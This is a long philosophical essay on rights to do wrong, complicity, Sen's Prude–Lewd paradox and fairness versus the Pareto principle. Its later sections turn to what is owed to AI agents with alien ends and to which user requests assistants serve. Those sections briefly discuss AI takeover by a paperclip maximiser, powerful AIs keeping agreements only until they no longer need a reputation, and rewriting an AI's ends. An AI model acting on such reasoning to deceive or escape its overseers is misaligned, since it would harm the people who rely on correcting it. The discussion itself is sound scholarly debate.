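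Liberto's other example of a mere wrong is letting a toddler drown to save an expensive suit. It is much harder to believe that this man has a claim against interference. If he was holding the only rope, nobody would hesitate to snatch it from him, and even Mill thought that society could compel people to save a life. Perhaps the toddler has a right to his help, which Atkins and Nance find fairly plausible. That answer would preserve Galston's limit, but it would also make it less certain that the lottery winner is safe from interference, since the charity might save children's lives. To defend the winner, one would have to say that a drowning child has a claim on the one man with a rope that distant children don't have on each rich person. A government could still tax the winner, along with everyone else, to help those distant children.

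A claim against the wrongdoer doesn't justify every way of stopping him. Atkins and Nance ask whether a reason to prevent an act would also be a reason to distract the person, intimidate him or break his legs. Breaking a man's legs could be justified to stop him from murdering someone, but not to stop him from stealing gravel.

Different people may also have different claims against the same man. The bride and groom can turn the grudge-holder away from their wedding without proving that he means harm, because it is their party. If his former friend sent him the letter in confidence, the friend may have a claim against his reading it aloud, and a guest who knew this could snatch it from him. If the letter contains nothing confidential and he only wants to be unpleasant in a public street, his neighbours may have to let him.

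### Arguing, shunning and refusing

Even when we may not stop someone from pursuing a bad end, we may still criticize it. Muñoz gives the example of someone who, when advised to get a flu shot, replies that he has a right to decide what happens to his body. He may have that right, but it doesn't address the claim that getting the shot would be wise or decent. Mill likewise thought that people could object when someone's choices harmed only himself, and could avoid him if they disliked his company.

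Osiel goes further and argues that societies can grant generous legal rights partly because people fear disgrace if they abuse them. American law makes it fairly easy to escape debts through bankruptcy, for example, but shame discourages people who could pay from filing. Muñoz notes that the shame also falls on people who went bankrupt through no fault of their own. A court could tell the two groups apart, but only by looking closely into everyone's affairs.

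Shaming people can come close to forcing them. Mill's principle restricted the moral coercion of public opinion as well as legal penalties, and he said we may avoid a person but not make a show of it. These limits protected people who harmed only themselves. He thought public opinion could justly punish those who hurt others or showed them too little consideration, even if they violated no legal rights. By this standard, people may try to shame the lottery winner into giving but may not organise a boycott of the sorter.

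*Rights to Do Wrong*, a set of Pomona College class notes on Waldron, records a student's objection that Waldron shows only that wrongdoers have a right against some kinds of interference. A man who says racist things has a right not to be bludgeoned, but other people may drown him out, so the student concludes that he has no right to say those things. This may be only a dispute about words, since most claim-rights protect people from some obstacles and not others. For example, a shopkeeper has a right to trade without having his windows broken, but his rivals may undercut him until he closes. Anyone who says that people have a right to do wrong should therefore specify which kinds of interference it protects them from.

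### Complicity

Helping is different from failing to interfere, because someone who knowingly contributes to another person's wrongdoing becomes complicit in it. If the neighbour drives the grudge-holder to the wedding, she is complicit in the humiliation because she knows about the letter, whereas a taxi driver who thinks he is an ordinary guest is not. She is complicit even if she drives him only for the petrol money and feels sorry for his friend, though she would be worse if she were looking forward to the humiliation.

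Philosophers disagree about whether a complicit person must make a difference to what happens. John Gardner, in "Complicity and Causality" (2007), held that accomplices do make a difference, through what the main wrongdoer does. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), thought that intentionally taking part in a wrong is enough. He discussed the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that a single airman could say the city would have burned without him. Similarly, the neighbour who drives the grudge-holder might reasonably care that she helped to humiliate the friend, even if the grudge-holder could easily have caught a bus and the friend is no worse off for the lift.

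Complicity isn't always wrong, as Schindler's collaboration with the SS suggests. Dealing with a wrongdoer also doesn't always make someone complicit. The baker who sells the grudge-holder his breakfast helps keep him alive but contributes nothing in particular to the scene at the wedding. Selling the lottery winner another racehorse is somewhere between that and clear complicity.

A claim against interference doesn't include a claim to assistance, even if helping would be harmless. What someone can claim depends on what duty others owe him, and a neighbour fulfils the duty not to lock a man in his house by leaving his door alone. If the claim did include assistance, everyone would have to help with every wrong they had no right to prevent. The racist group could demand that a printer produce its leaflets, and he would have less freedom to follow his conscience than the group has to do wrong.

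People can owe help for other reasons. They may have promised it, or taken a job such as delivering the post, which does not include judging people's letters. Refusing can also be wrong even when nobody has a right to the help. Korsgaard, for example, thinks people are wrong to limit their help to ends they approve of. And if the neighbour owned the only shop for miles, refusing to sell the sorter food until she gave up her pebbles would be hard to distinguish from force.

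The line between refusing to help and interfering is usually clear enough. Suppose the neighbour agrees to give the grudge-holder a lift and learns about the letter only halfway to the wedding. She may stop at the next village and tell him she won't take him any further, but she may not lock the doors and drive him twenty miles in the other direction.

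## What happens to rights when people care how others live?

If the pebble-sorter's street voted on whether she could keep her trays, she might lose, but a right to be left alone would protect her from the result. Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, started from the common complaint that majority rule can override private choices like hers. Sen thought that someone should be free to have pink walls or sleep on her belly, even if most of the neighbours want her to have white walls or sleep on her back. He then proved that rights like these can conflict even with what everybody wants, including the people who hold the rights.

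In his example, two men, Prude and Lewd, could each read the only copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it. If somebody must, he would rather suffer through it himself than think of Lewd enjoying it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he relishes the thought of Prude's shock. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

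Sen asked whether any rule for ranking outcomes on society's behalf could satisfy three conditions. Minimal liberty requires that at least two people each have at least one pair of outcomes on which society must accept their own ranking. The idea is that these outcomes differ only in something private. The weak Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, says that if every person prefers one outcome to another, it is the better one for society. Unrestricted domain means that the rule has to work whatever preferences people have. The ranking also mustn't go round in a circle, since it would then have no best outcome. But in the example it does:

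1. Whether Lewd reads the book or leaves it on the shelf is his own business, and he prefers to read it. So society must rank "Lewd reads it" above "no one reads it".
2. Whether Prude reads it or leaves it on the shelf is his own business, and he prefers to leave it. So society must rank "no one reads it" above "Prude reads it".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the weak Pareto principle society must too.
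4. So Prude's reading it is better than Lewd's reading it, which is better than nobody's reading it, which is better than Prude's reading it.

Whatever the outcome, someone can therefore object. If nobody reads the book, society has overridden Lewd on a private matter, and if Prude reads it, society has overridden Prude on one. If Lewd reads it, both men would rather Prude had.

D. K. Osborne argued in 1975 that liberty and unanimity can't conflict, because rights matter only when people disagree and the Pareto principle applies only when they agree. Sen answered that the conflict comes from combining comparisons. Each of the first three steps is reasonable on its own, but no ranking can include all three.

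### Minding the other man's reading

The cycle depends on how much each man cares about what the other reads. Suppose Prude would lose 1 unit if he read the book himself and 3 if Lewd read it, while Lewd would gain 1 if he read it himself and 3 if Prude read it.

| Outcome | Prude, from his own reading | Prude, from Lewd's reading | Prude, total | Lewd, from his own reading | Lewd, from Prude's reading | Lewd, total |
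|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one reads it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prude reads it | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Lewd reads it | 0 | −3 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If Prude lost only half a unit from Lewd's reading, he would rather Lewd read the book than read it himself. The two men would then disagree about step 3, and society could rank Lewd's reading first and Prude's last without a cycle. The same would happen if Lewd gained only half a unit from Prude's reading. The cycle arises only if each man cares more about the other's reading than about his own.

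Ronald Dworkin called preferences like theirs about each other external preferences, and he would have left them out of the count. Without them, Lewd's reading the book is clearly best, since he wants to read it and Prude doesn't. But Howard Chang, who would normally leave such preferences out too, points out that this choice violates the weak Pareto principle. Leaving them out is meant to protect people from their neighbours' meddling, but here it gives both men an outcome they like less than an available alternative.

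Dropping the third condition and assuming that people don't have preferences like these would do little for the sorter, because the right would then work only among people who don't care how others live. Giving up Sen's idea of liberty may not help either. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's and leads to a version of the same paradox.

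### Leaving a unanimous wish out

Sen's own answer was to give up the Pareto principle as a universal rule. He granted that there is "something very central" in the idea that a community can't reject its members' unanimous preferences, but he thought the reasons for those preferences matter. Prude doesn't want to read the book, and prefers reading it only because that keeps it away from Lewd. Sen thought such a preference need not count towards a social choice.

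The answer works well if Prude agrees. He might dislike the idea of Lewd reading the book and still think that his distaste shouldn't decide what Lewd reads. If he asks society to ignore his distaste, step 3 has no unanimous preference to rely on, and Lewd can read the book. Sen noted that one person who respects other people's rights in this way is enough to prevent the conflict.

It works less well if both men want their preferences to count. An outsider then has to tell them that Lewd must be the one to read the book, for the sake of a liberty that neither wants to use. This looks like what Smart called "rule worship", sticking to a rule when breaking it would be better for everyone concerned.

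Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), denied that rights belong in the social ranking. On his view, people first exercise their rights, which fixes some features of the world, and a social ranking may then be used to choose among the remaining outcomes. Prude decides not to read the book, which rules out the outcome where Prude reads it. Lewd decides to read it, which rules out the outcome where nobody does. Only the outcome where Lewd reads it remains, so no ranking is needed.

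This describes ordinary rights better than Sen's condition does. A woman who paints her walls pink is claiming that the choice is hers, not that pink walls are better for society. Mihai Ungureanu argues that Nozick's constraints can't be represented in Sen's framework at all. But Nozick avoids the cycle by not asking which outcome is best, and both men can still say that another outcome would be better. If they have rights over their own reading, they might also use those rights to make a deal.

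### A deal between Prude and Lewd

Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights. In the example, Prude's right is supposed to get him "no one reads it" instead of "Prude reads it". But if he uses it, Lewd will read the book, the outcome Prude likes least. Prude does better by giving up his right in return for Lewd's promise not to read the book. Society can then drop step 2 and rank "Prude reads it" first, "Lewd reads it" second and "no one reads it" last.

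Sen objected that whenever meddling makes personal rights conflict with the Pareto principle, Gibbard's proposal gives up the rights. Chang replies that a right is given up only when its holder cares more about meddling than about using it, so nobody else makes that choice for him. This seems a good answer, since part of what makes reading the book Prude's own business is that he may decide what his freedom not to read it is worth.

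The deal does depend on what Lewd would do without it. Suppose he secretly finds the novel dull and would never read it for its own sake. Prude could then refuse the deal and get the outcome he likes best. If Lewd pretends to be eager, Prude will give up his right in order to prevent something that was never going to happen, and Prude's consent will show much less about what he wanted.

Even a deal made in good faith may fail. Once Prude has the book, he does best by putting it in a drawer, since nobody will then read it. Sen pointed out that Lewd may have no way to make sure that Prude reads it. If Lewd expects to be cheated, he will keep the book and read it himself, which is where they started. To enforce the deal, somebody would have to watch Prude read or test him on the book.

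Chang thinks this difficulty is only practical, and Sen agrees that a trade can be worth having even if people can't bring it about. But Prude's reading the book under supervision is a different outcome from his reading it because he keeps his word. With the numbers above, each man gains 2 units from the deal compared with Lewd's reading the book. If supervision makes Prude worse off by more than 2 units, he would rather let Lewd read it. The two men would then not both prefer the enforced deal, so the Pareto principle would give nobody a reason to enforce it.

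Sen also doubted that they would want a deal, since they might think that a good liberal chooses his own books and lets other people choose theirs. Chang replies that if Lewd refuses for this reason, he doesn't prefer the deal, all things considered, so his refusal doesn't override a unanimous preference. Sen can answer that Lewd would still be happier with the deal and that the Pareto principle should be about happiness. But Chang points out that the principle could then conflict with liberty even if there were only one person in the world. She might leave a book unread because of a moral commitment, even though she knew she would enjoy it. Anyone who respected her choice would have little reason to accept a principle that ranked reading the book above leaving it unread.

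Sen and Chang disagree less about the law than about whether Lewd, if he is a good liberal, should have qualms about proposing the deal. Sen accepts that people should generally be able to trade rights of this kind, and Chang thinks that a judge who voided the deal in the name of liberty would not be very liberal. Brian Barry thought Lewd need not have qualms, because liberal principles protect people from unwanted interference and don't forbid them to bargain. That seems right about the men's rights, though it doesn't make Lewd's pleasure in shocking Prude any more admirable.

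### A penny for everyone

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that the trouble isn't confined to liberty. They call a view a notion of fairness if it judges policies partly by something other than how well off each person is. This includes retribution and compensation, and also any refusal to count malice. Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, explain why any such view can conflict with what everybody prefers:

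1. If fairness has any weight of its own, we can imagine two regimes, Fair and Unfair, such that every person is equally well off in both but Fair ranks higher.
2. A third regime, Unfair-II, is exactly like Unfair except that it is slightly cheaper to run, which leaves each person a penny better off.
3. If fairness has more than negligible weight, a penny each can't make up for the unfairness, so Fair still ranks above Unfair-II.
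4. But everyone is better off in Unfair-II than in Fair.
5. So the ranking puts a regime that is worse for everyone on top.

For example, Fair might make wrongdoers compensate their victims. In Unfair, wrongdoers pay higher fines instead and social insurance compensates the victims, so everyone is as well off as in Fair.

Kaplow and Shavell think the conflict is even clearer when everyone is in the same position. Suppose all drivers are equally likely to injure someone or be injured, and face the same costs. A fair rule that produces less well-being overall than another rule must then produce less for each driver. They conclude that fairness should have no independent weight in assessing policy. They prove the general conflict formally in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001).

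Chang answers them much as Gibbard answered Sen. Everyone has a right to the fair outcome but can waive it, and if everyone prefers another outcome, society should rank that one higher. Fairness decides the ranking only when departing from the fair outcome would make somebody worse off. In the example, he would rank Unfair-II first, Fair second and Unfair last. This ranking never places an outcome above one that everybody prefers, but fairness still has some influence, because Fair ranks above Unfair.

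Kaplow and Shavell think this gives fairness almost no weight, because a gain of even a billionth of a cent for each person could outweigh the worst unfairness. They say they wouldn't take seriously a notion of fairness that only broke ties. But on Chang's view, fairness does much more than break ties. If one person would be a penny worse off in Unfair-II than in Fair, fairness could still rule out Unfair-II, even if everyone else would be far better off.

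That makes a penny very important. Chang says this is because it determines whether anyone has to lose for other people's benefit. He adds that a penny can also change a utilitarian's choice, but only when the options were already almost equally good, whereas here it can determine whether a very large unfairness matters at all.

Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, also accepts that the ranking of two outcomes can depend on whether a third is available. If Lewd can't read the book's language and can't learn it, Prude has no reason to give up his right, so nobody reading the book ranks above Prude reading it. If Lewd can read the language, the order reverses. Kaplow and Shavell call this dependence absurd. It would be strange if the rankings measured how good each outcome is in itself, but it is normal in a bargain. A tenant may accept a higher rent because her landlord would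 otherwise sell the house, but refuse it if he can't sell.

In 2003, Chang and the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden accepted that the result holds for a single society with one set of preferences. They objected that welfarism, as social choice theorists define it, also requires the same ranking of welfare levels for every possible set of preferences, and that the proof needs further assumptions to show this. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) replied that the objection was correct but that they thought it irrelevant, because people who believe that the punishment should fit the crime want that principle to affect decisions within their own society.

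### When the victim agrees

Sen compares taxing a richer person with letting a poorer one torture him, where each person is equally well off either way. This case is a harder test for Chang, who prefers the tax. If the torture left each of them a penny better off than the tax would, both would prefer the torture, and on Chang's theory society should rank it higher.

Chang can say that forbidding the torture would protect nobody, since the richer person would rather be tortured than pay the tax. This is a reasonable answer if the richer person understands what he is agreeing to and the tax is fair. He would prefer to avoid both, but he has no right to avoid a fair tax. Someone who still thinks a government shouldn't offer him the choice has to give up the Pareto principle as a universal rule, as Sen did.

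The judge and economist Richard Posner would make a sadist buy his victims' consent at whatever price they asked. Suppose the grudge-holder offers his former friend £5,000 to sit through a reading of the letter at the wedding, and the friend, who needs the money, accepts. If the bride and groom don't mind, nobody can stop the reading on the friend's behalf. The neighbour with the empty seat might now agree to drive because she wants the friend to have his £5,000, but she still doesn't need to count the grudge-holder's pleasure.

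## What is owed to peaceful agents with alien ends?

The pebble-sorter is easy to live with partly because she is one woman and needs only a porch. If she wanted to turn the whole planet into sorted pebbles and could do it, her neighbours would be terrified of her. Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence often imagine a similar agent, the paperclip maximiser. This AI is far more capable than any human being, and its only final end is to maximise the number of paperclips. It has nothing against people, but it kills them all because it can make paperclips out of their atoms.

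Hardly anybody cares about paperclips. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith (2024) explains that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, uses such an empty end so that his audience won't sympathise with the machine. On Street's view, a consistent maximiser has every reason to make paperclips, but that leaves open whether anyone else has a reason to let it.

### Bad taste and bad behaviour

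Carlsmith argues that the paperclip maximiser's taste is not the main problem with it. He compares it to a utilitarian who wants as much pleasure in the universe as possible. If she were powerful enough, she would replace human bodies with whatever arrangement of matter produced the most pleasure. Pleasure is a better goal than paperclips, but people would have as much reason to fear her as to fear the maximiser.

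Both of them lack what Carlsmith calls niceness, which means giving the preferences of others some intrinsic weight. If a group of aliens don't want to die, that is in itself a pro tanto reason not to kill them, whatever else they want. He thinks niceness also requires us not to enslave them, to treat them with respect, and to help them on their own terms when that requires little sacrifice. It doesn't require us to share their ends, especially if those ends are evil and not merely meaningless. He also rejects the view that morality consists only of satisfying everyone's preferences, partly because some people are sadists.

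People who worry about paperclip maximisers have two different fears. One is that the AI will kill people, steal what they own and overthrow their governments. The other is that it will control the future and fill it with worthless things. Carlsmith thinks people confuse these fears when they say that the AI has "the wrong values", although different moral rules apply to each case. Someone may kill five intruders if that is the only way to stop them from murdering him, but he may not run over five bystanders to reach a hospital in time to save his own life. An AI is like the intruders if it attacks people, but not if it only wants odd things.

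### The neighbours with the paperclips

Carlsmith isolates the fear of waste by imagining humans who have loved paperclips since the 1960s. They are kind and scrupulously law-abiding, and they make paperclips with their own money and stack them in their garages. One of their neighbours listens to noise music, another collects stamps, and another gets drunk in front of bad television. Most liberals would say that all of them may do as they like with their own time and money. Carlsmith calls a wish to stop them a meddling preference, because it is about what people do with things that are properly theirs. Dworkin and Chang would leave such wishes out when adding up preferences.

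This tolerance doesn't extend to a man who wants to torture people in his back garden, because his victims' bodies aren't his to use. Carlsmith thinks the same would be true of someone who ran minds capable of suffering on a home computer. Yudkowsky once tried to persuade an interviewer that the interviewer would want to take over an alien society, and he imagined the aliens practicing something like factory farming. Carlsmith points out that the suffering makes this persuasive. If the aliens were peaceful, didn't suffer, and spent all their resources on paperclips, he thinks the interviewer should mostly leave them alone, even if they weren't very happy and the interviewer much preferred fun to paperclips.

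Some commenters on the essay thought that the human paperclip-lovers seem harmless because they are human. One, oligo, imagined them arguing over brands, splitting into sects and still caring about friends and sex, and expected their descendants to lose interest eventually. Another, Slimepriestess, suggested that alien ends might be more like experimental music, which people can admire without understanding. An observer may be missing something, as with the boys and their lanterns in William James's essay. But people tolerate stamp collectors without finding stamps charming, and the maximiser is supposed to be a case in which the observer isn't missing anything.

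### When they own nearly everything

Carlsmith then supposes that the paperclip-lovers are cleverer and more productive than everyone else. Every trade they make is honest and benefits both sides, and other people become richer and healthier because of them. But they gradually acquire most of the world's capital, and eventually most of the resources of the future. Everyone else keeps a secure garden that is very large by today's standards, while the paperclip-lovers turn nearly all the reachable galaxies into paperclips.

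If AIs turned the galaxies into paperclips without breaking a law or hurting anyone, Carlsmith thinks it would be "a catastrophic waste of potential" but very different from murder and theft. Trying to reach the galaxies first would be like racing another country to settle uninhabited land, whereas resisting a murderous AI would be like fighting off an invasion. People who prefer joy and beauty to paperclips may compete for the galaxies, but their preference doesn't justify violence.

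These judgments are consistent. The lottery winner who gives nothing to charity also wastes his money, and his neighbours may not take it from him. But the winner already owns his money, while Carlsmith says that distant galaxies don't meaningfully belong to anyone. A law that limited each group's share before anyone arrived would take nothing from the paperclip-lovers. Carlsmith sets aside why the government in his story doesn't intervene, and he leaves open whether it could tax rich paperclip-lovers to help poor people who like staples. A commenter, Q Home, doubted that the trades were really consensual if everyone could predict the result and many people objected to it. Calling the trades coercive seems too strong, but a series of harmless sales can leave outsiders with very little, and governments already break up companies for similar reasons. So people may be able to prevent much of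 the waste without becoming aggressors.

Carlsmith accepts that niceness isn't enough for a good future. Everyone could respect property rights while the agents who feel love or joy lawfully lost their property and died out. To prevent that, some agents who care about love and joy need to keep enough power to protect them.

His story also assumes that the paperclip-lovers will stay nice once they are powerful. Steven Byrnes, who says he has no firm position, listed reasons to doubt that powerful AIs would. An AI that cares only about the distant future can keep agreements while it needs a good reputation and break them later, so it might outcompete one that really respects boundaries. Attack may become easier than defence. An AI that wants allies could copy itself instead of winning others over. Byrnes also wondered how one AI could prove to another that it runs the code it shows. Carl Shulman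 suggested that they could build a third AI together to carry out their deal, and take turns handing it small amounts of their resources. This might make a deal between two AIs safer, but people would need a way to check the third AI before they could rely on it too.

### Whose wishes count?

Twenty years before Carlsmith's essay, Yudkowsky considered in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) what programmers should do if they could build an AI powerful enough to decide the future. He proposed that the AI do what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, as far as their wishes would then agree. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred has decided on box A, but his volition is for box B.

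Yudkowsky hoped this would filter out some immoral ends, using people's own ideals. In his example, Fred also wants to kill Steve, and Fred says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he believes hatred never justifies killing, and if he hated less he would be horrified by what he had wanted. His volition therefore doesn't include the murder. But someone else's volition could include a grudge that would survive any amount of reflection. Yudkowsky would then rely on other people's opposition, though not on a simple majority vote. He thought a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%, and that blocking something should take less agreement than making it happen.

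Even so, cruel wishes could have too much influence. In a 2023 note to a later account, Yudkowsky, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to one way of combining people's wishes, in which everyone bargains and a lottery picks a dictator if they can't agree. Suppose 99% of people would create a heaven worth 1 unit to each person, and 1% would create a hell for everyone else worth −100. For an ordinary person, the lottery is worth:

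0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

An empty future would be worth 0, which is slightly better. So the 1% could demand all the resources in return for not creating hell, and the others would be better off accepting. If cruel ends have an equal place in this bargain, the people who hold them can therefore get all the resources.

Yudkowsky includes every living human because he thinks a programmer who consulted only his friends would be a jerk to everyone else. He also thinks including everyone is the easiest rule to agree on. Alice can't expect Carol to support an AI that follows Alice's wishes rather than Bob's, but all three might accept one that follows everybody's. Programmers who have accepted the rule are also less tempted to take over the world.

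Carlsmith thinks these reasons extend beyond human beings. Suppose the programmers, when they make their choice, already share the world with intelligent AIs that matter morally and have very different values. Excluding these AIs because they aren't human would be prejudice in favour of one's own species. If the programmers excluded them because their values would make the future worse by our standards, the same reason would justify excluding many people, and perhaps everyone except the programmers.

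In the comments, Wei Dai replied that humans should keep control until they understand morality better. They could still share power later, but if they gave away most of the universe and then found that this was a moral catastrophe, they might not be able to undo it. Carlsmith answered that the programmers could say the same about sharing power with the rest of humanity. Wei Dai thought the cases differed, partly because people would distrust and fight programmers who kept all the power. Wei Dai also argued that small groups have done badly at working out morality by themselves, while humanity as a whole has a record of progress in philosophy that AIs lack.

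The point about conflict would apply to AIs too, if they were strong enough to fight, so it is mainly about prudence. The point about philosophy is better, but Wei Dai said he would reconsider if AIs showed that they were good at philosophy and not merely persuasive. Neither point shows that an AI's wishes count for nothing.

A harder problem is that AIs can multiply. The commenter tailcalled pointed out that someone could make huge numbers of copies of the simplest thing whose boundaries others have to respect. If each copy had an equal say, whoever owned the most computers would decide the future. Carlsmith could answer that respecting an agent is different from giving it a vote. A million copies might each have a claim not to be tortured without their maker getting more influence than anyone else.

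### Good neighbours and good heirs

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has asked which AIs would be worth leaving the world to, even if they didn't want what we want. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather put it in charge than accept a 10% chance of human extinction and a 90% chance of an AI that tries to do what people want. He thinks compassionate people may confuse whether an AI is a good successor with whether we should treat it well. He sees the relationship between the two questions as complex and subtle, according to *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*. The pebble-sorter's neighbours, for example, owe her respect even if they don't want to leave the town to her.

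Christiano also warns that companies could design AIs to seem sympathetic. He thinks an AI with its own values could just as easily resemble an automated PepsiCo, spreading through the universe to maximise profit, as the child people often picture, who will grow up to make strange art. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many people expect too little good from such AIs because they imagine paperclip maximisers or minds with random preferences. Its evidence, which includes a Twitter poll, is fairly weak, but the general point is reasonable, since actual AIs might want things that humans could recognise as worthwhile.

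Christiano believes at least some AIs with other values would be good successors. In an example he admits is implausible, people simulate evolution until it produces a civilisation. They then test whether its members would hand over their own world to a similar civilisation rather than risk extinction, and put them in charge only if they would. If every civilisation did this, the decent ones would in effect swap worlds, which Christiano thinks would be better for them than each running a 10% risk of extinction.

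The test is about how the successors treat strangers, so whether they like paperclips doesn't seem to matter. But their history may explain much of their appeal as heirs, since creatures who evolved as we did would probably have friends and look after their young. A paperclip maximiser might pass the same test if it calculated that swapping worlds would lead to more paperclips, and few people would be glad to have it as an heir. Christiano would still prefer to build an AI that does what people want because, much as Wei Dai argues, this leaves time to think before doing anything irreversible.

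People could avoid some of these problems by not creating such agents. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky's main advice in 2008 was not to create them, at least until people were much better prepared. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep them from threatening humanity without mistreating them. For example, rewriting an AI's ends might make everyone safer, but a person would have a strong objection to being treated that way.

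### Does it have to feel anything?

So far the paperclip-makers have all been capable of feeling. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, considers whether an agent must be able to feel for its ends to matter. He starts with a lifeless universe in which nothing matters, then adds Chris, who cares only about building domino towers. It seems to Tomasik that towers now matter in a way. If he also adds Dorothy, whose desire that there be no towers is twice as strong, preventing the towers is better. By the same reasoning, we would have some reason to help conscious aliens who wanted above all to compute digits of pi.

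Tomasik is inclined to extend this concern to alien agents that aren't conscious, and appeals to the Golden Rule. He cares most about reducing suffering, and he would want others to help with that, not just make him happy with a drug that erased his concern. So he thinks he should do what other agents care about most. He later admitted that the argument is slightly circular, because treating others as you would have them treat you already assumes that what people want is what counts. One could instead improve others' feelings as one would like one's own improved, but that rule would give nothing to an agent without feelings.

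In a conversation that Tomasik records, a friend says that something without feelings is no more valuable than a rock. Tomasik replies that what such an agent wants is valuable to the agent. But it is unclear how anything could be valuable to an agent that feels nothing. Radio Man seems to have no reason to turn on radios, and an insentient maximiser may be like him but very good at planning. By definition, it lacks the feeling of attraction that Smithies and Weiss find missing in him. Someone who thinks agency is enough can answer that the machine has a system of plans it can revise. This ability makes the machine better at getting paperclips, but doesn't obviously give it a reason to want them.

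If agency is enough to give ends moral weight, we need to say how much agency is required. Tomasik is willing to give a tiny weight to the "preference" of a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees, though he would rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave a mouse shivering for 30 seconds. Companies pursue goals more cleverly than thermostats do, but he doesn't care about them apart from the people in them. He suggests this may be because he finds it easier to imagine being an alien than being a company, which may explain his sympathy but is a poor reason to give the alien more weight.

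Carlsmith is also open to tolerating and respecting agents that aren't sentient. He worries that our concept of consciousness may turn out to be confused, as phlogiston was. Aliens might look at human brains, find that they lacked some feature the aliens prized, and decide that humans didn't matter. A commenter, Paradiddle, noticed that most of this supports being cautious when we aren't sure whether something is sentient, rather than the claim that sentience is unnecessary for moral concern. A one in ten chance that a machine suffers gives us a reason to avoid hurting it, but that reason would disappear if we learned that it felt nothing.

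Carlsmith also argues that tolerance exists partly to help agents with different values cooperate, which they can do whether or not they are conscious.

| If an end's weight rests on | A shivering mouse | An insentient paperclip-maker that keeps its agreements | A thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentience | some | none | none |
| agency | some, if a mouse is enough of an agent | some | very little or none |
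| prospects of cooperation | none | some, while each side has something to offer | none |

Cooperation can't be the only basis for what is owed, because the mouse has nothing to offer. Carlsmith avoids part of this problem by asking who would have been a good partner in other circumstances. That test would protect weak agents as well as strong ones, but it still leaves out the mouse. It also makes what is owed depend on what kind of agent something is, much as the agency view does.

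Cooperation may also give us reasons of a different kind. If people promise an insentient AI a warehouse in return for its work, they have a reason to give it the warehouse, and perhaps a stronger one if other AIs are watching whether humans keep their word. But as with the neighbour's promise to carry pebbles, these reasons don't show that the AI's wish for paperclips has any weight.

Suppose an insentient machine has been making paperclips in an abandoned shed for years. It harms nobody, and nobody has promised it anything. A walker who wants to eat his lunch in silence could switch it off. If agency alone is enough to give the machine's end weight, he has a small reason to leave it running. The comparison with Radio Man suggests that he has none. But if he isn't certain that the machine feels nothing, he can avoid the risk of harming it by eating in the next field.

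## Should an AI assistant defer to its users' ends or filter them?

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for their own ends. These assistants can now write people's letters, shop for them and deal with strangers on their behalf. The companies that make the assistants have to decide which of their users' ends the assistants should serve.

Suppose an assistant receives four requests. Rawls's grass-counter wants a spreadsheet for recording blades of grass. A man who has inherited £200,000 wants a plan for spending all of it on a monument to his god. The grudge-holder, who never got his lift to the wedding, wants a letter to all the guests that will humiliate his former friend. A fraudster wants an email, supposedly from a bank, that will get pensioners to reveal their passwords.

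A neighbour with one hour to spare might refuse to help someone count blades of grass because somebody else needs a meal. An AI assistant can make a spreadsheet for the count in seconds without depriving anyone of a meal, so it would need some other reason to refuse.

### Six things to serve

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel listed six things an AI could serve: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. Here is roughly how an AI serving each one would handle the four requests.

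| The assistant serves | Grass spreadsheet | Monument | Humiliating letter | Fraudulent email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the user's instructions | makes it | plans it | writes it | writes it |
| what he means by them | makes it | plans it | writes it | writes it |
| the preferences his behaviour reveals | makes it, since he counts every day | plans it, if he has long gone without things for his god | writes it | writes it |
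| the preferences he would have if rational and informed | makes it, unless he counts only because he is afraid of people | depends on what he would want after reflection | refuses, if he would be ashamed of the grudge | refuses, if he would be ashamed of the fraud |
| his interests | makes it, if counting is good for him | may suggest a smaller one | depends on whether revenge benefits him | depends on whether the money benefits him |
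| moral values | makes it | plans it, unless he owes the money to somebody | refuses, on most people's morality | refuses |

People's instructions don't always match their intentions. If the heir asks for the largest monument that £200,000 will buy, he presumably doesn't want one made of polystyrene. But if the assistant better understands what the grudge-holder means, it will only write a crueller letter. An assistant that served his considered preferences or his interests might not write the letter, but only for his own sake. If he would still want revenge after careful thought, and would benefit from it, neither aim gives the assistant any reason to consider his friend.

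Gabriel favoured moral values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) quotes his definition, in which the AI does "what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society". This leaves open whose morality the AI should follow. A man who believes that honour requires revenge would get his letter from an assistant that followed his own morality, but probably not from one that followed his society's. Gabriel thought designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept.

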